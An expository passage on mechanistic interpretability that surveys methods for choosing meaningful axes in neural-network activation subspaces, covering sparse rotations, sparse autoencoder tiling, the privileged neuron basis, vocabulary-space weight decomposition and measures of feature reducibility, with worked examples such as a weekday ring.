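Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, looked for a sparse rotation of a whole layer in networks that classify images. Such a layer has one activation vector $x$ for each location in the image. They turned each axis $w_i$ into a detector with an output between 0 and 1,

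$$y_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{w_i^\top x - b_i}{M_i}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function, $b_i$ a threshold and $M_i$ the width of the transition. Ideally the outputs at each location would be one-hot, with one detector near 1 and the others near 0. A patch of image may show a car, a plane or sky, but not all three.

To encourage sparsity, they divided each output by the sum of the outputs, $q_i = y_i/\sum_j y_j$, and minimized the entropy $-\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$. Low entropy isn't enough alone, because the proportions can look sparse even when every output is tiny, and one detector can respond at every location while the rest stay inactive. They added penalties for locations where even the largest output is weak and for detectors that rarely respond, and a term that favors a clear margin. Without the penalty on inactive detectors, the new axes matched human concepts much worse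 overall than the network's own channels did. A plain rotation can't fail in this way, because it has no thresholds that could make an axis inactive.

Doumanoglou and colleagues labeled each axis with the concept whose outlines in annotated images overlapped most with the locations where the axis responded. With all the penalties, the total overlap across axes was higher than for the networks' own channels in the last spatial layer of four networks. The number of different concepts found, weighted by quality, rose clearly in one of the two networks they studied most closely and stayed about the same in the other.

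Doumanoglou and colleagues also compared their axes with 660 directions that another method had learned from labeled examples. The sparse rotation had the higher total overlap but covered fewer different concepts, because several axes often received the same label. They take this as a sign that some concepts occupy more than one direction, with different axes covering different examples. If so, the rotation found real structure, but treating each axis as a separate concept would overcount the concepts.

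Doumanoglou and colleagues' method also requires perpendicular axes, which they defend for concepts that are independent or exclude each other. The directions learned from labels are mostly close to perpendicular, with average angles of 86 and 88 degrees in two networks. But the smallest angles were 46 and 58 degrees, and the researchers concede that their method doesn't handle concepts that tend to appear together, such as a car and its wheels.

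### What extra directions change

On the weekday ring, no rotation of the two axes brings the average sum of absolute coefficients below 1.268. Using seven directions, one through each day, lowers it to 1, and each input is reconstructed perfectly from a single direction. This is the sparsest possible description of the ring, but it doesn't identify a preferred pair of axes because the ring has none.

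Seven directions are enough only because there are seven points. For a feature that varies continuously, Dalili and Mahdavi prove a lower bound. Let the feature lie in a subspace of dimension $d_f$ and fill at least a patch of a sphere of radius $t$ there. If a dictionary may use at most $k < d_f$ directions per input and must reconstruct every point to within $\varepsilon$, the number of directions it needs is at least

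$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d_f-k)/k},$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. For a circle in a plane with one direction per input, the exponent is 1. An error of 10% of the radius then takes 16 lines through the origin, and an error of 1% takes 158. An SAE that allows only nonnegative coefficients needs about twice as many, because each direction covers only half a line. With six dimensions and two directions per input, the exponent is 2, so ten times the accuracy requires about a hundred times as many directions. Once $k$ reaches $d_f$, an ordinary basis does the job exactly.

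A dictionary that is free to use a whole basis may still prefer more directions. Dalili and Mahdavi show this for the penalty $\lambda\|a\|_1$ on the coefficients $a$, which many SAEs use, again for a feature spread evenly over a sphere. Start with an orthonormal basis of the feature's subspace. The penalty shrinks every active coefficient by $\lambda$, so on inputs where all coefficients are active, an error of size $\lambda$ remains along each basis direction. Now add a unit vector with coordinates $c$ whose signs match those of the input. Its dot product with the remaining error is

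$$\lambda\,(|c_1| + \dots + |c_{d_f}|) = \lambda\|c\|_1,$$

and using a new direction lowers the loss when this exceeds $\lambda$. It always does, because $\|c\|_1 > 1$ for every unit vector that doesn't lie along a basis direction. In a plane, the diagonal gives $1.41\lambda$. The loss therefore falls even though the basis could already express every point, provided that $\lambda$ is below $t/\sqrt{d_f}$.

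So under this penalty, having separate directions for a feature is not evidence that the feature has separate parts. The same effect occurs beyond spheres. On the cross plane, adding directions for the four corners lowers the average absolute total from 0.200 to 0.194, so an SAE with spare capacity would reduce its penalty by giving "both active" its own direction.

The theorem assumes ideal coefficients and doesn't cover the common TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients instead of penalizing their size. Dalili and Mahdavi tested TopK on artificial data and counted how many directions made up 90% of the activity (measured by squared length) in a known feature's subspace. When they halved the number of active directions from 64 to 32, the count for 16-dimensional features rose from about 32 to 647, and reconstruction got worse. For four-dimensional features, the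 count stayed near 8. That fits the covering bound, because features with more dimensions are the first to have too few active directions.

### Tiles on curved features

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways an SAE can represent a curved feature. It can capture the feature by using the same few directions for every point and letting their coefficients trace out the curve, or tile the feature by giving each region its own directions. In their artificial data, with 512 directions in a 128-dimensional space, capture worked best when about four directions were active. With fewer, the SAE split the shapes across unrelated groups of directions. When more were active, many redundant directions responded to each point and lost their specificity, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

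They then looked at Llama 3.1 8B, where activations for days, ages, temperatures and colors lie on smooth curves and surfaces. Moving an activation along a curve, say from Wednesday toward Thursday, changes the model's output smoothly, so the model uses the shape. Existing SAEs mixed capture with tiling. Some directions responded to a narrow range of values, often narrower than seemed useful, while several directions overlapped on other ranges. Dalili and Mahdavi found a similar spread in an SAE for Mistral-7B. They selected 77 directions that responded to names of months, and the twelve largest contributors among these accounted for only 28% of the activity.

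Bhalla and colleagues think tiling explains several known complaints about SAEs. Two training runs can divide the same curve at different places, so their directions don't match even if both reconstruct it well. Strengthening a single direction can push an activation off the curve instead of along it. Someone who labels the directions one by one may miss that they belong together, or may give a fragment a meaning it doesn't have.

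Defenders of SAEs can reply that a tile may be a good description without being an axis. Neuroscientists have long studied populations of cells that each respond to a limited range of some quantity and together signal its value. On the weekday ring, the seven tiles are labeled "Monday" to "Sunday", the same descriptions that the preimages give. These labels are correct, easy to check and more informative than a label for either axis of any pair. Bhalla and colleagues agree that an SAE with low reconstruction error must preserve the shape of the data, and that the problem lies in how the SAE's directions organize the data.

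Bhalla and colleagues also show that one can partly repair the organization afterward. Tiles of one feature tend to exclude each other, while directions that jointly capture a feature tend to be active together. The researchers recorded which directions were active on each input and fitted an Ising model, borrowed from physics, to estimate how strongly each pair tends to be active together or exclude each other. In the artificial data, the strongly linked directions formed groups that matched the true shapes. In language models, the method recovered known curves and suggested new ones, although directions that respond to several unrelated things made it less reliable. Comparing only the angles between directions, as earlier work had done, wasn't always enough.

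A tile's label describes a place on the feature, and the tile's boundaries depend partly on the dictionary. For weekdays, the data determine the boundaries, since there is nothing between Monday and Tuesday. For a continuous quantity such as curve orientation, a dictionary with 32 evenly spaced directions would give each direction about 11 degrees, and one with 64 would give each about half that. The label "curves at about 20 degrees" could be accurate in the first dictionary and have no single counterpart in the second, even though both describe the same network.

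## The case for axes set by the network's own computation

On the plane of the four seasons, ICA returned one pair of axes for general text and another for weather reports, although the network had not changed. Some researchers take their axes from the network's computation instead, because activation statistics describe the inputs at least as much as the network. They think an axis deserves a label if a later part of the network reads along it, an earlier part writes along it, or a nonlinearity acts on it separately. The evidence that an axis meets one of these conditions is in the weights, which stay the same when the corpus changes.

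Two networks could produce exactly the same cross plane but use it differently. In one, one later neuron responds to the first coordinate and another to the second. In the other, the only neurons that use the plane respond to the sum of the coordinates or to their difference. ICA and varimax would return the arms of the cross for both networks, because they use only the points, even though the second network never uses either arm on its own.

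### Where the architecture has axes

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define a privileged basis as one with which the architecture encourages features to align, because it applies a transformation that treats those axes differently from rotated ones. By this definition the residual stream has almost no privileged axes. For a rotation $Q$ of the whole stream, the compensation in the other weights that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah described is simple. Replace every matrix $W_{\text{read}}$ that reads from the stream by $W_{\text{read}}Q^\top$, and every matrix $W_{\text{write}}$ that writes to it by $QW_{\text{write}}$. If $r$ was the old residual vector and $a$ a layer's internal result, then

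$$(W_{\text{read}}Q^\top)(Qr) = W_{\text{read}}\,r, \qquad Qr + QW_{\text{write}}\,a = Q(r + W_{\text{write}}\,a).$$

Every layer receives the same numbers as before, so the outputs are identical. This also holds with normalization by overall size, provided one first moves its scale for each coordinate into the next matrix. An older kind of normalization also subtracts the average of the entries, which singles out the direction along which all entries are equal. The other directions can still be chosen freely.

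Inside an MLP layer the same trick fails, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so it turns the inputs $(1, -1)$ of two neurons into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, we get $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. In general, no later matrix can correct this difference, so the neuron axes are part of the computation.

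*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) lists the changes that leave a small ReLU transformer's function intact. One can rotate the residual stream and the internal coordinates of each attention head, since the head uses only dot products of vectors in those coordinates. One can't mix neurons, but only reorder them or multiply a neuron's input weights by a positive number and divide its output weights by the same number.

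### What training adds

A network whose architecture has no preferred axes can still acquire some in training. Some residual coordinates are far larger than the rest, and Caples and Neuhaus recount that Anthropic's researchers ruled out several causes, leaving Adam, the optimizer that trains most language models. Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's gradient, so on the first step every weight with a nonzero gradient moves equally far. A gradient of $(1,0)$ then produces a move along $(1,0)$. In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient is $(0.71, 0.71)$ and produces a move along $(1,1)$, which is 1.41 times as long. Ordinary gradient descent would make the same move in both cases.

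An outsized coordinate need not correspond to a concept, though. If training placed features on individual residual coordinates, two training runs of the same model should agree up to the order and signs of the coordinates. McCann tested this on nine runs of Pythia-70m, a language model with 512 residual coordinates, that started from different random seeds. For each comparison, McCann fed both runs the same text and computed the orthogonal matrix that best maps one set of activations onto the other,

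$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I}\ \|A_N O - A_0\|_F,$$

where each row of $A_N$ and $A_0$ holds one centered activation, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Over 56 comparisons, $R$ looked like a rotation drawn uniformly at random. Its average distance from the identity was 31.99, against 32.00 expected for a random rotation, and its eigenvalues were spread around the unit circle as a random rotation's would be.

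These two checks are weaker than they sound, because a reordering of the coordinates could pass both. The squared distance from the identity is $2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$, and a reordering that leaves almost no coordinate in its place has a trace near zero, so its distance is also about 32. If it moves the coordinates in a few long cycles, its eigenvalues are nearly evenly spaced on the circle too. McCann's search for the reordering closest to $R$ is more informative. The closest one was at a distance of 29.6, only 7% nearer than the identity, and McCann attributes even that gain to searching over so many reorderings. So the coordinates of one run seem to have no counterparts among those of another. A few outlier coordinates could still recur, since they would barely affect averages over 512 coordinates.

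Other results in the study make "uniformly random" look too strong, or at least poorly tested. Directions with little variance hardly influence the fit, so noise may determine much of $R$. McCann also trained sparse autoencoders on the separate runs, and their output directions matched across runs with average cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.93. If the two frames differed by a random rotation, a direction's best match among several thousand others would have a cosine similarity below 0.2. McCann explains this by saying that the output directions align while the input directions do not, but the output directions also have to reconstruct the rotated activations. The dictionaries may have started from the same random directions and moved little, which would explain the match without shared features.

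The transfer results are also mixed. A sparse autoencoder from one run usually reconstructed another run's activations worse than a constant would, and rotating the activations first raised the explained variance to 85 to 99%. But in McCann's smaller test model, an autoencoder also explained 94 to 98% of the variance of Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the features match. A better test is whether a feature becomes active on the same tokens in both runs. In Pythia, the average correlation on this test was at most 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it, so the rotation recovers part of the shared structure.

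McCann also compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a single run. The distance was 16.8, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.72 between each coordinate axis and its own image under $R$. This is expected if the coordinates were mostly an accident of where training started. A label for the 17th residual coordinate therefore probably describes something specific to one training run.

### Finding the axes that later layers use

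The residual symmetry also indicates what to look at instead. If the stream turns by $Q$, a subspace basis $U$ becomes $QU$ and a reading matrix $W$ becomes $WQ^\top$. Their product does not change:

$$(WQ^\top)(QU) = WU.$$

Whatever one learns from $WU$ is thus the same in every rotated copy of the network. The procedure for a given subspace is short.

1. Choose a later component that reads from the stream, and let $W$ be its input matrix, with any normalization scales included.
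2. Compute $WU$. Since $W(UU^\top x) = (WU)z$, this smaller matrix determines everything the component takes from the subspace.
3. Inspect the rows. In an MLP layer, row $i$ is the direction inside the subspace along which neuron $i$ reads, and its length is the neuron's sensitivity.
4. Compute the singular value decomposition $WU = P\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $UV$ are perpendicular directions in activation space, in order of how strongly the component responds to them.

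The starting basis does not affect the outcome. Replacing $U$ by $UA$, for any rotation $A$ inside the subspace, turns $V$ into $A^\top V$, and $UA\,A^\top V = UV$. But if two singular values are equal, their two directions are determined only up to rotation. If the values are merely close, a small change in the weights can rotate those axes by a large angle.

The two imaginary networks show why the rows matter. Suppose the neurons of the first read along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and those of the second along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Both versions of $WU$ have singular values 1 and 1, so the decomposition does not determine axes for either, whereas the rows give the arms in the first case and the diagonals in the second. The decomposition misses this difference because it computes $V$ only from $(WU)^\top WU$, and rotating the component's outputs leaves that matrix unchanged. This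 loses nothing if the component is purely linear, but for neurons it discards the axes on which the nonlinearity acts.

Using the network's computation as the criterion doesn't guarantee that a subspace has axes. If seven neurons each read toward one day on the weekday ring, the two singular values are again equal, at $\sqrt{3.5} \approx 1.87$. The rows are seven directions in a plane, the same as the tiles of a sparse dictionary, and no pair of them is a better choice of axes than the others.

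Attention takes a little more care because a head's internal coordinates are arbitrary. A head scores a position by the dot product of a query vector $q$ with $W_K x$, where $W_K$ is its key matrix. The subspace contributes $(U^\top W_K^\top q)\cdot z$ to this score, so each query defines one reading direction in the subspace. Finding these directions requires collecting the queries that actually occur. MLP neurons also define writing directions. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector $w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream, so it writes into the subspace along $U^\top w_{\text{out}}$.

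Weights alone don't determine how much a direction matters. The activations may never vary along a direction to which a neuron is very sensitive, or they may never reach the neuron's threshold. One remedy is to decompose $WUC^{1/2}$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the coordinates. This makes the axes depend on the corpus again, but only through how it weights the directions that the component reads.

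Gradients summarize all later layers at once, but McCann's results suggest that they can be poor predictors of an intervention's effect. In five small trained transformers, a gradient-based prediction of what happens when a component's output is replaced by its average had correlations with the true effects between −0.63 and 0.59. For the six layers of one Pythia-70m run, the correlation was 0.05. Averaging gradients along the whole path from the average to the actual activation raised it to 0.98, but that method equals the measured effect by a mathematical identity, apart from numerical error, so the higher figure mainly checks that the calculation works.

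### Interventions on a single axis

Axes read from the weights are predictions that one can test by editing activations, but only with edits that depend on the choice of axes. Removing a whole subspace changes $x$ to $x - UU^\top x$, which is the same for every rotation of the axes. NDM's patching also edits whole subspaces, so its results support the subspaces but are not evidence for or against any particular axes inside them.

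Distributed alignment search has the same limitation, although it learns its subspace from causal experiments. A researcher proposes a variable that the network might compute, such as whether one number exceeds another. The method then searches for a subspace where swapping the contents between two inputs changes the output as swapping the variable's value would. This swap is the same patch that Huang and Hahn made, so it again depends only on $UU^\top$, and if a variable has a four-dimensional subspace, the method doesn't determine axes within it. Giving each of several variables its own one-dimensional subspace does fix the axes, but they then depend on which variables the researcher chose.

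Editing along one axis is different. Steering adds $\alpha u$ to the activation, for a unit vector $u$ in the subspace, and single-axis ablation subtracts $(u^\top x)\,u$. Both depend on $u$. Return to the cross plane and let two later ReLU neurons compute

$$A = \max(0,\ z_1 - 0.5), \qquad B = \max(0,\ z_2 - 0.5).$$

A step of 0.6 from the origin along the first arm activates $A$ and leaves $B$ at zero. A step of the same length along a diagonal moves each coordinate by only 0.42, and neither neuron activates.

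Ablation distinguishes the bases even more clearly. For an input at $(1, 0)$, where $A$ is active, removing the first arm silences $A$ and removing the second has no effect. With the diagonals as axes, removing one leaves $(0.5, -0.5)$ and removing the other leaves $(0.5, 0.5)$, so either removal silences $A$. An experimenter using the diagonals would conclude that the network needs both axes for a feature that lies on a single arm. Removing the whole plane gives $(0, 0)$ with either basis.

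This example depends on the thresholds. If all later components were linear, a diagonal step would have exactly the scaled sum of the effects of two steps along the arms, and no axis would stand out until someone decided which outputs should change separately. Single-axis edits can also move an activation to a point the network never produces, such as $(0.5, -0.5)$, where its response may be weak evidence about its ordinary behavior.

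A preliminary note by Goel, Kauvar and Turner in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives some direct evidence that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model. McCann's steering experiments illustrate that a direction means little apart from the weights that read it. Three steering vectors made in one Pythia run, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, disturbed other runs' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as the outputs of the run they came from.

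### What neurons say about a subspace without neurons

If nonlinearities make neuron axes special, neurons should be good units for explaining a model. Several results from 2026 have weakened the case against them. For years most researchers thought neurons were poor units because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and this was a main reason for training sparse autoencoders.

Arora and colleagues compared units by how few of them suffice for a task. Their tests asked Llama 3.1 8B to choose between verb forms, such as "are" and "is" after "The parents". They ranked the units by estimated influence, kept the top $k$, and set all others to their averages. Let $m$ be the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb. They then measured

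$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing kept})},$$

where 1 means that the kept units reproduce the full effect. As a second check they removed only the kept units, which should destroy the effect.

Circuits built from neurons inside the MLP layers were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP outputs. Each output is a fixed linear function of the neuron activations, so the difference comes from describing the same contribution in different coordinates. Earlier comparisons had used the output coordinates to represent "neurons", which made neurons look much worse than they are. A better method for ranking the units closed the remaining gap to sparse autoencoders, and about 200 neurons were nearly enough to reproduce the model's behavior. Choosing a verb's number is a simple task built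 from templates, so this result doesn't show that every behavior has a small neuron circuit. Arora and colleagues also found small groups of neurons for separate steps of a harder task, such as identifying a city's state before naming that state's capital.

This neuron result is the most relevant to a residual subspace because MLP outputs use the same coordinates as the residual stream. It supports using the directions that neurons read from and write to instead of the stream's own coordinates.

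In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have a single main job. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. About 90% of the poles had one main job, 7% had two related ones, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Many apparently unrelated responses turned out to be offshoots of one idea. For example, one neuron at first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

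Cammarata concedes that the number of neurons that pass depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one includes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70% of 500 sampled neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning by the new count, while in 2023 Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of that model's neurons. The article also reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that one can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does.

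In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how the model uses its neurons and how well descriptions predict their activations, instead of judging what the neurons mean. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on every pass, the language-modeling loss rose by 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. They also sorted each neuron's strong activations by the circuits involved and found that most neurons have one dominant role, although some have several unrelated ones. A neuron's strong activations are therefore the ones worth labeling. For a subspace, this suggests weighting a reading direction by the inputs that strongly activate the neuron.

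*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron writes rather than what activates it. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron adds "John" both to answers naming the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to answers naming the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention John. Such neurons look like arbitrary mixtures when judged by their inputs, but Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Its companion, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reports that neurons' output vectors steer models about as well as trained methods do.

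The John neuron is relevant to labelling directions inside a subspace. A direction's top-activating examples may look unrelated because of what causes a neuron to write along it, even though the components that read the direction respond to something those examples have in common.

Despite these findings, a residual subspace is not itself a set of neurons. Each MLP layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, so every later layer reads from a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream along 3,072 directions, and every earlier layer writes to it along as many. These directions could form a few tight clusters, which would give the subspace natural axes, or they could be spread throughout it. Evidence that each neuron has a clear function doesn't show which is true.

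Some researchers expect the second outcome. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical model squeezes extra features into the residual stream as almost perpendicular directions but not into its neurons, because the stream has a greater need for compression and compressing everywhere would create too much interference. If that is right, neurons may be clean units in exactly the cases where a subspace of the stream holds more meaningful directions than it has dimensions, so that no orthonormal basis could give each direction its own axis.

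### The vocabulary as a reader

The unembedding matrix is the last component to read the residual stream, and it turns the final residual vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Tokens are already labeled, unlike the coordinates of the stream. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) uses these tokens to split a neuron's weights into separate directions without running any text through the model.

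Their method, ROTATE, starts from a neuron's weight vector $w$ and the vocabulary scores $wT$, where $T$ is the unembedding matrix. If $w$ promotes one coherent concept, a few tokens should score far above the rest, which gives the scores high kurtosis. Avrahamy and colleagues first checked this prediction on neurons that earlier researchers had tied to single concepts. In one model, the median neuron in this group had higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers, and in another model the figure was 95%.

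ROTATE then looks for a vector $v$ of the same length as $w$ that minimizes

$$-\lambda\log\big(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(vT)\big) + 1 - \frac{w\cdot v}{\|w\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The first term rewards high kurtosis over the vocabulary, and the rest keeps $v$ close to the original weights. After each run, the method masks the tokens that contribute most of the kurtosis and starts again, so that later runs find other directions. Avrahamy and colleagues did 50 runs per weight vector and call the resulting directions vocabulary channels.

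A "rotation" here moves one vector to a new direction rather than changing the basis of a subspace, and the channels need not be perpendicular. The score would also work inside a subspace. One could project each token's column of $T$ into the subspace and apply varimax or ICA to these projections instead of to a sample of activations. The resulting axes would not depend on the corpus, and they would be those that affect the model's output for a few tokens very differently from the rest.

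To test the channels, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each one and write 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the neuron responded significantly more to the texts that fit. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, 71% of ROTATE's channels passed, compared with 49% for the better of two methods based on sparse autoencoders and 25% for a random baseline. In the other three layers tested, 46 to 58% of ROTATE's channels passed, compared with 34 to 46% for the better autoencoder method. The autoencoders had been trained to describe activations, not weights, which puts them at some disadvantage.

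High kurtosis alone doesn't explain ROTATE's success, since FastICA did no better than chance on the same kind of weights in Gemma 2. ROTATE also depends on how directly a layer's vectors relate to the vocabulary, and Avrahamy and colleagues chose their main test layers with that in mind. A subspace that carries position or the previous token for middle layers to use may hardly affect the final scores. Attention heads and neurons read that subspace, so the vocabulary would be the wrong place to look for its axes.

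### When readers disagree

The main objection to taking axes from the computation is that several components can read the same subspace along different axes. On the plane of the four seasons, a neuron that promotes "snow" might read along the winter direction, while another that promotes "daylight" reads along the diagonal between spring and summer. Each direction has a clear use, but no pair of perpendicular axes includes both.

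One can check for such conflicts with the matrices already computed. For a reader $W_j$, let $M_j = (W_jU)^\top(W_jU)$. The eigenvectors of $M_j$ are that reader's singular directions, and two readers share a full set of perpendicular axes exactly when $M_1M_2 = M_2M_1$. Suppose that the first reader has singular values 2 and 1 along the arms of the cross, and the second has the same values along the diagonals. Then

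$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix}2.5 & 1.5\\ 1.5 & 2.5\end{pmatrix},$$

and the products differ. Pooling the readers makes matters worse. The sum $M_1 + M_2$ has its leading eigenvector at 22.5 degrees, halfway between the two readers' preferred directions, and so returns an axis that neither of them uses.

Defenders can answer that the labels should then name the reader as well as the direction. "This is the direction along which layer 9 detects winter" remains true whatever other layers do. They can also cite Shone and Dunlap, who moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most of them. That result would be surprising if readers at different depths used unrelated axes. But it concerns the directions in which neurons write, and those directions could have the same meaning for two readers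 that divide the surrounding subspace differently.

McCann's small transformers, which learned to track nested brackets, raise a further difficulty. A rotation aligned the activations of different runs well enough to restore nearly all of an autoencoder's reconstruction quality. But even after a search over rotations, neuron orders and scales, the weights differed far more than they should have for equivalent networks, and the measured importance of components correlated between runs at only 0.52 to 0.69. The search may have missed a better alignment. If it didn't, two runs can have nearly the same activation geometry but compute differently with it, so an axis read from one run's weights need not exist in the other. That supports the claim that activations alone don't reveal the computation, but it also means that axes read from weights may describe one trained network and not what such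 networks generally learn.

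## How to tell whether a subspace can be split

ICA and varimax return axes for any plane, even one with no preferred axes, such as the plane of the weekday ring. Before naming any axes, a researcher should therefore check whether the subspace contains separable parts and whether they can be separated in only one way. A subspace may have one preferred set of axes, none, or several that the network uses side by side.

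### Reducible and irreducible features

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, defined when a feature really needs more than one dimension. For them a feature $f$ assigns a vector of $d_f$ numbers to every input on which it is active. It is reducible if some rotation $R$ and shift $c$ divide it into two parts,

$$Rf + c = \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix},$$

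that meet one of two conditions. Either the parts are independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, or their distribution is a mixture,

$$p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b), \qquad 0 < w < 1,$$

whose two pieces never overlap. Here $\delta(b)$ puts all the probability at $b = 0$, so the second part vanishes on a share $w$ of the active inputs. Engels and colleagues suggest latitude and longitude as an example of independent parts, and the breed of a dog, with one direction per breed, as an example of a mixture. A feature that no rotation and shift can reduce is irreducible.

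Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so they also defined two indices:

$$S(f) = \min_R\, I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\Big).$$

The separability index $S$ is the mutual information between the parts at the rotation that makes it lowest. ICA tries to lower the same quantity. In a plane, the mixture index $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of active inputs that fit in a thin band around a single line. A high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$ point to an irreducible feature. For planes, Engels and colleagues estimated $S$ by trying 1,000 angles and counting points on a 40-by-40 grid. They used gradient descent with $\epsilon = 0.1$ to find the band containing the most active inputs.

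You can calculate both indices by hand for the cross and the ring. The last row gives the values Engels and colleagues measured for a weekday plane in GPT-2.

| Plane | $S$ (bits) | $M_{0.1}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cross, all inputs | 0 | 0.900 |
| Cross, active inputs only | 0.35 | 0.474 |
| Weekday ring | 1.95 | 0.286 |
| Weekday plane in GPT-2 | 0.95 | 0.475 |

As one would hope, the ring's two coordinates share a lot of information however the axes are rotated. They share the least when one axis runs through a day. The coordinate on that axis then leaves three pairs of days tied, but it still supplies 1.95 of the 2.81 bits needed to identify the day. The other coordinate identifies the day by itself, so the two share all 1.95 bits. No thin band holds more than two of the seven days.

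The cross is a harder case. Over all inputs, its coordinates are independent and $S$ is 0. But the definition counts only inputs on which the feature is active, which excludes the origin. The coordinates are then dependent, because if one is zero the other can't be. Coordinates along the arms share 0.75 bits of information and those along the diagonals only 0.35, so the index favors the diagonals. The answer can therefore depend on which inputs count as active. The mixture condition still makes the plane reducible, since the second coordinate is zero on 47% of the active inputs. But it doesn't single out the arms, because the line through the tips $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ contains just as many inputs.

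Taken literally, the mixture condition also makes the ring reducible, because a line through any two of the days misses the other five. Any feature with finitely many values is reducible in the same way. Only the indices therefore distinguish the ring from the cross, and they measure how reducible a feature is rather than whether it is reducible. Engels and colleagues concede that this degree may be subjective. The measured weekday plane falls between the two examples, probably in part because its points lie at varying distances from the center.

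NDM deliberately groups mutually exclusive features in one block. Under the mixture condition, such a block can count as reducible even though no rotation gives every feature its own axis. In Huang and Hahn's toy network, for example, one can label twenty locations in a six-dimensional block, but the block has only six perpendicular axes.

### Circles that language models compute with

To search for irreducible features, Engels and colleagues grouped the directions of GPT-2 sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. They computed the indices on planes spanned by neighboring principal components and averaged them across planes. They then ranked 1,000 groups by $(1 - M_\epsilon)\,S$. The three groups whose circles they had already spotted by eye ranked 9th (weekdays), 15th (years of the twentieth century) and 28th (months). A second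 ranking rule moved the months to 105th, and Engels and colleagues don't know whether the other high-scoring groups hold features that nobody has interpreted yet. The indices are therefore useful for screening, but a high score doesn't establish that a group is one feature.

They also tested whether models use the circles, with 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar prompts about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a model can have them and still fail at the arithmetic.

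For the two larger models, they fitted a linear map from the top five principal components of the activation on the day or month word to a circle. They moved the activation to another day's place on that circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

The fit is weak evidence, since a linear map from five dimensions can bring seven points fairly close to almost any arrangement. A second experiment is more convincing because the plane came from the autoencoder groups, and Engels and colleagues used day labels only to fit the circle inside it. Moving the activation in this plane at layer 8 of Mistral made the new answer score 2.01 higher than the original on average, compared with 2.58 for the five-component fit. At layer 6, the plane from layer 8 still gave a difference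 of 2.32, while the five-component fit from layer 8 had almost no effect.

Engels and colleagues then moved the Mistral activation to each point on a grid inside and outside the circle and recorded the model's top answer. They conclude that the model encodes the day in the angle. Computing an angle requires both coordinates, whichever axes one picks, so for this task it makes sense to read the plane as a whole. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" landed partway toward the next day, which suggests that the ring is more than seven isolated points.

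Their definition is purely statistical and uses none of this. They considered an alternative that calls a space reducible if passing its parts through the later layers separately and adding the results leaves the model's answer unchanged. They set it aside because it requires a chosen set of prompts and so can't discover features unsupervised. But this alternative fits the question about axes better because it depends on what the network does with the parts.

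### Comparing the data with a rotated copy

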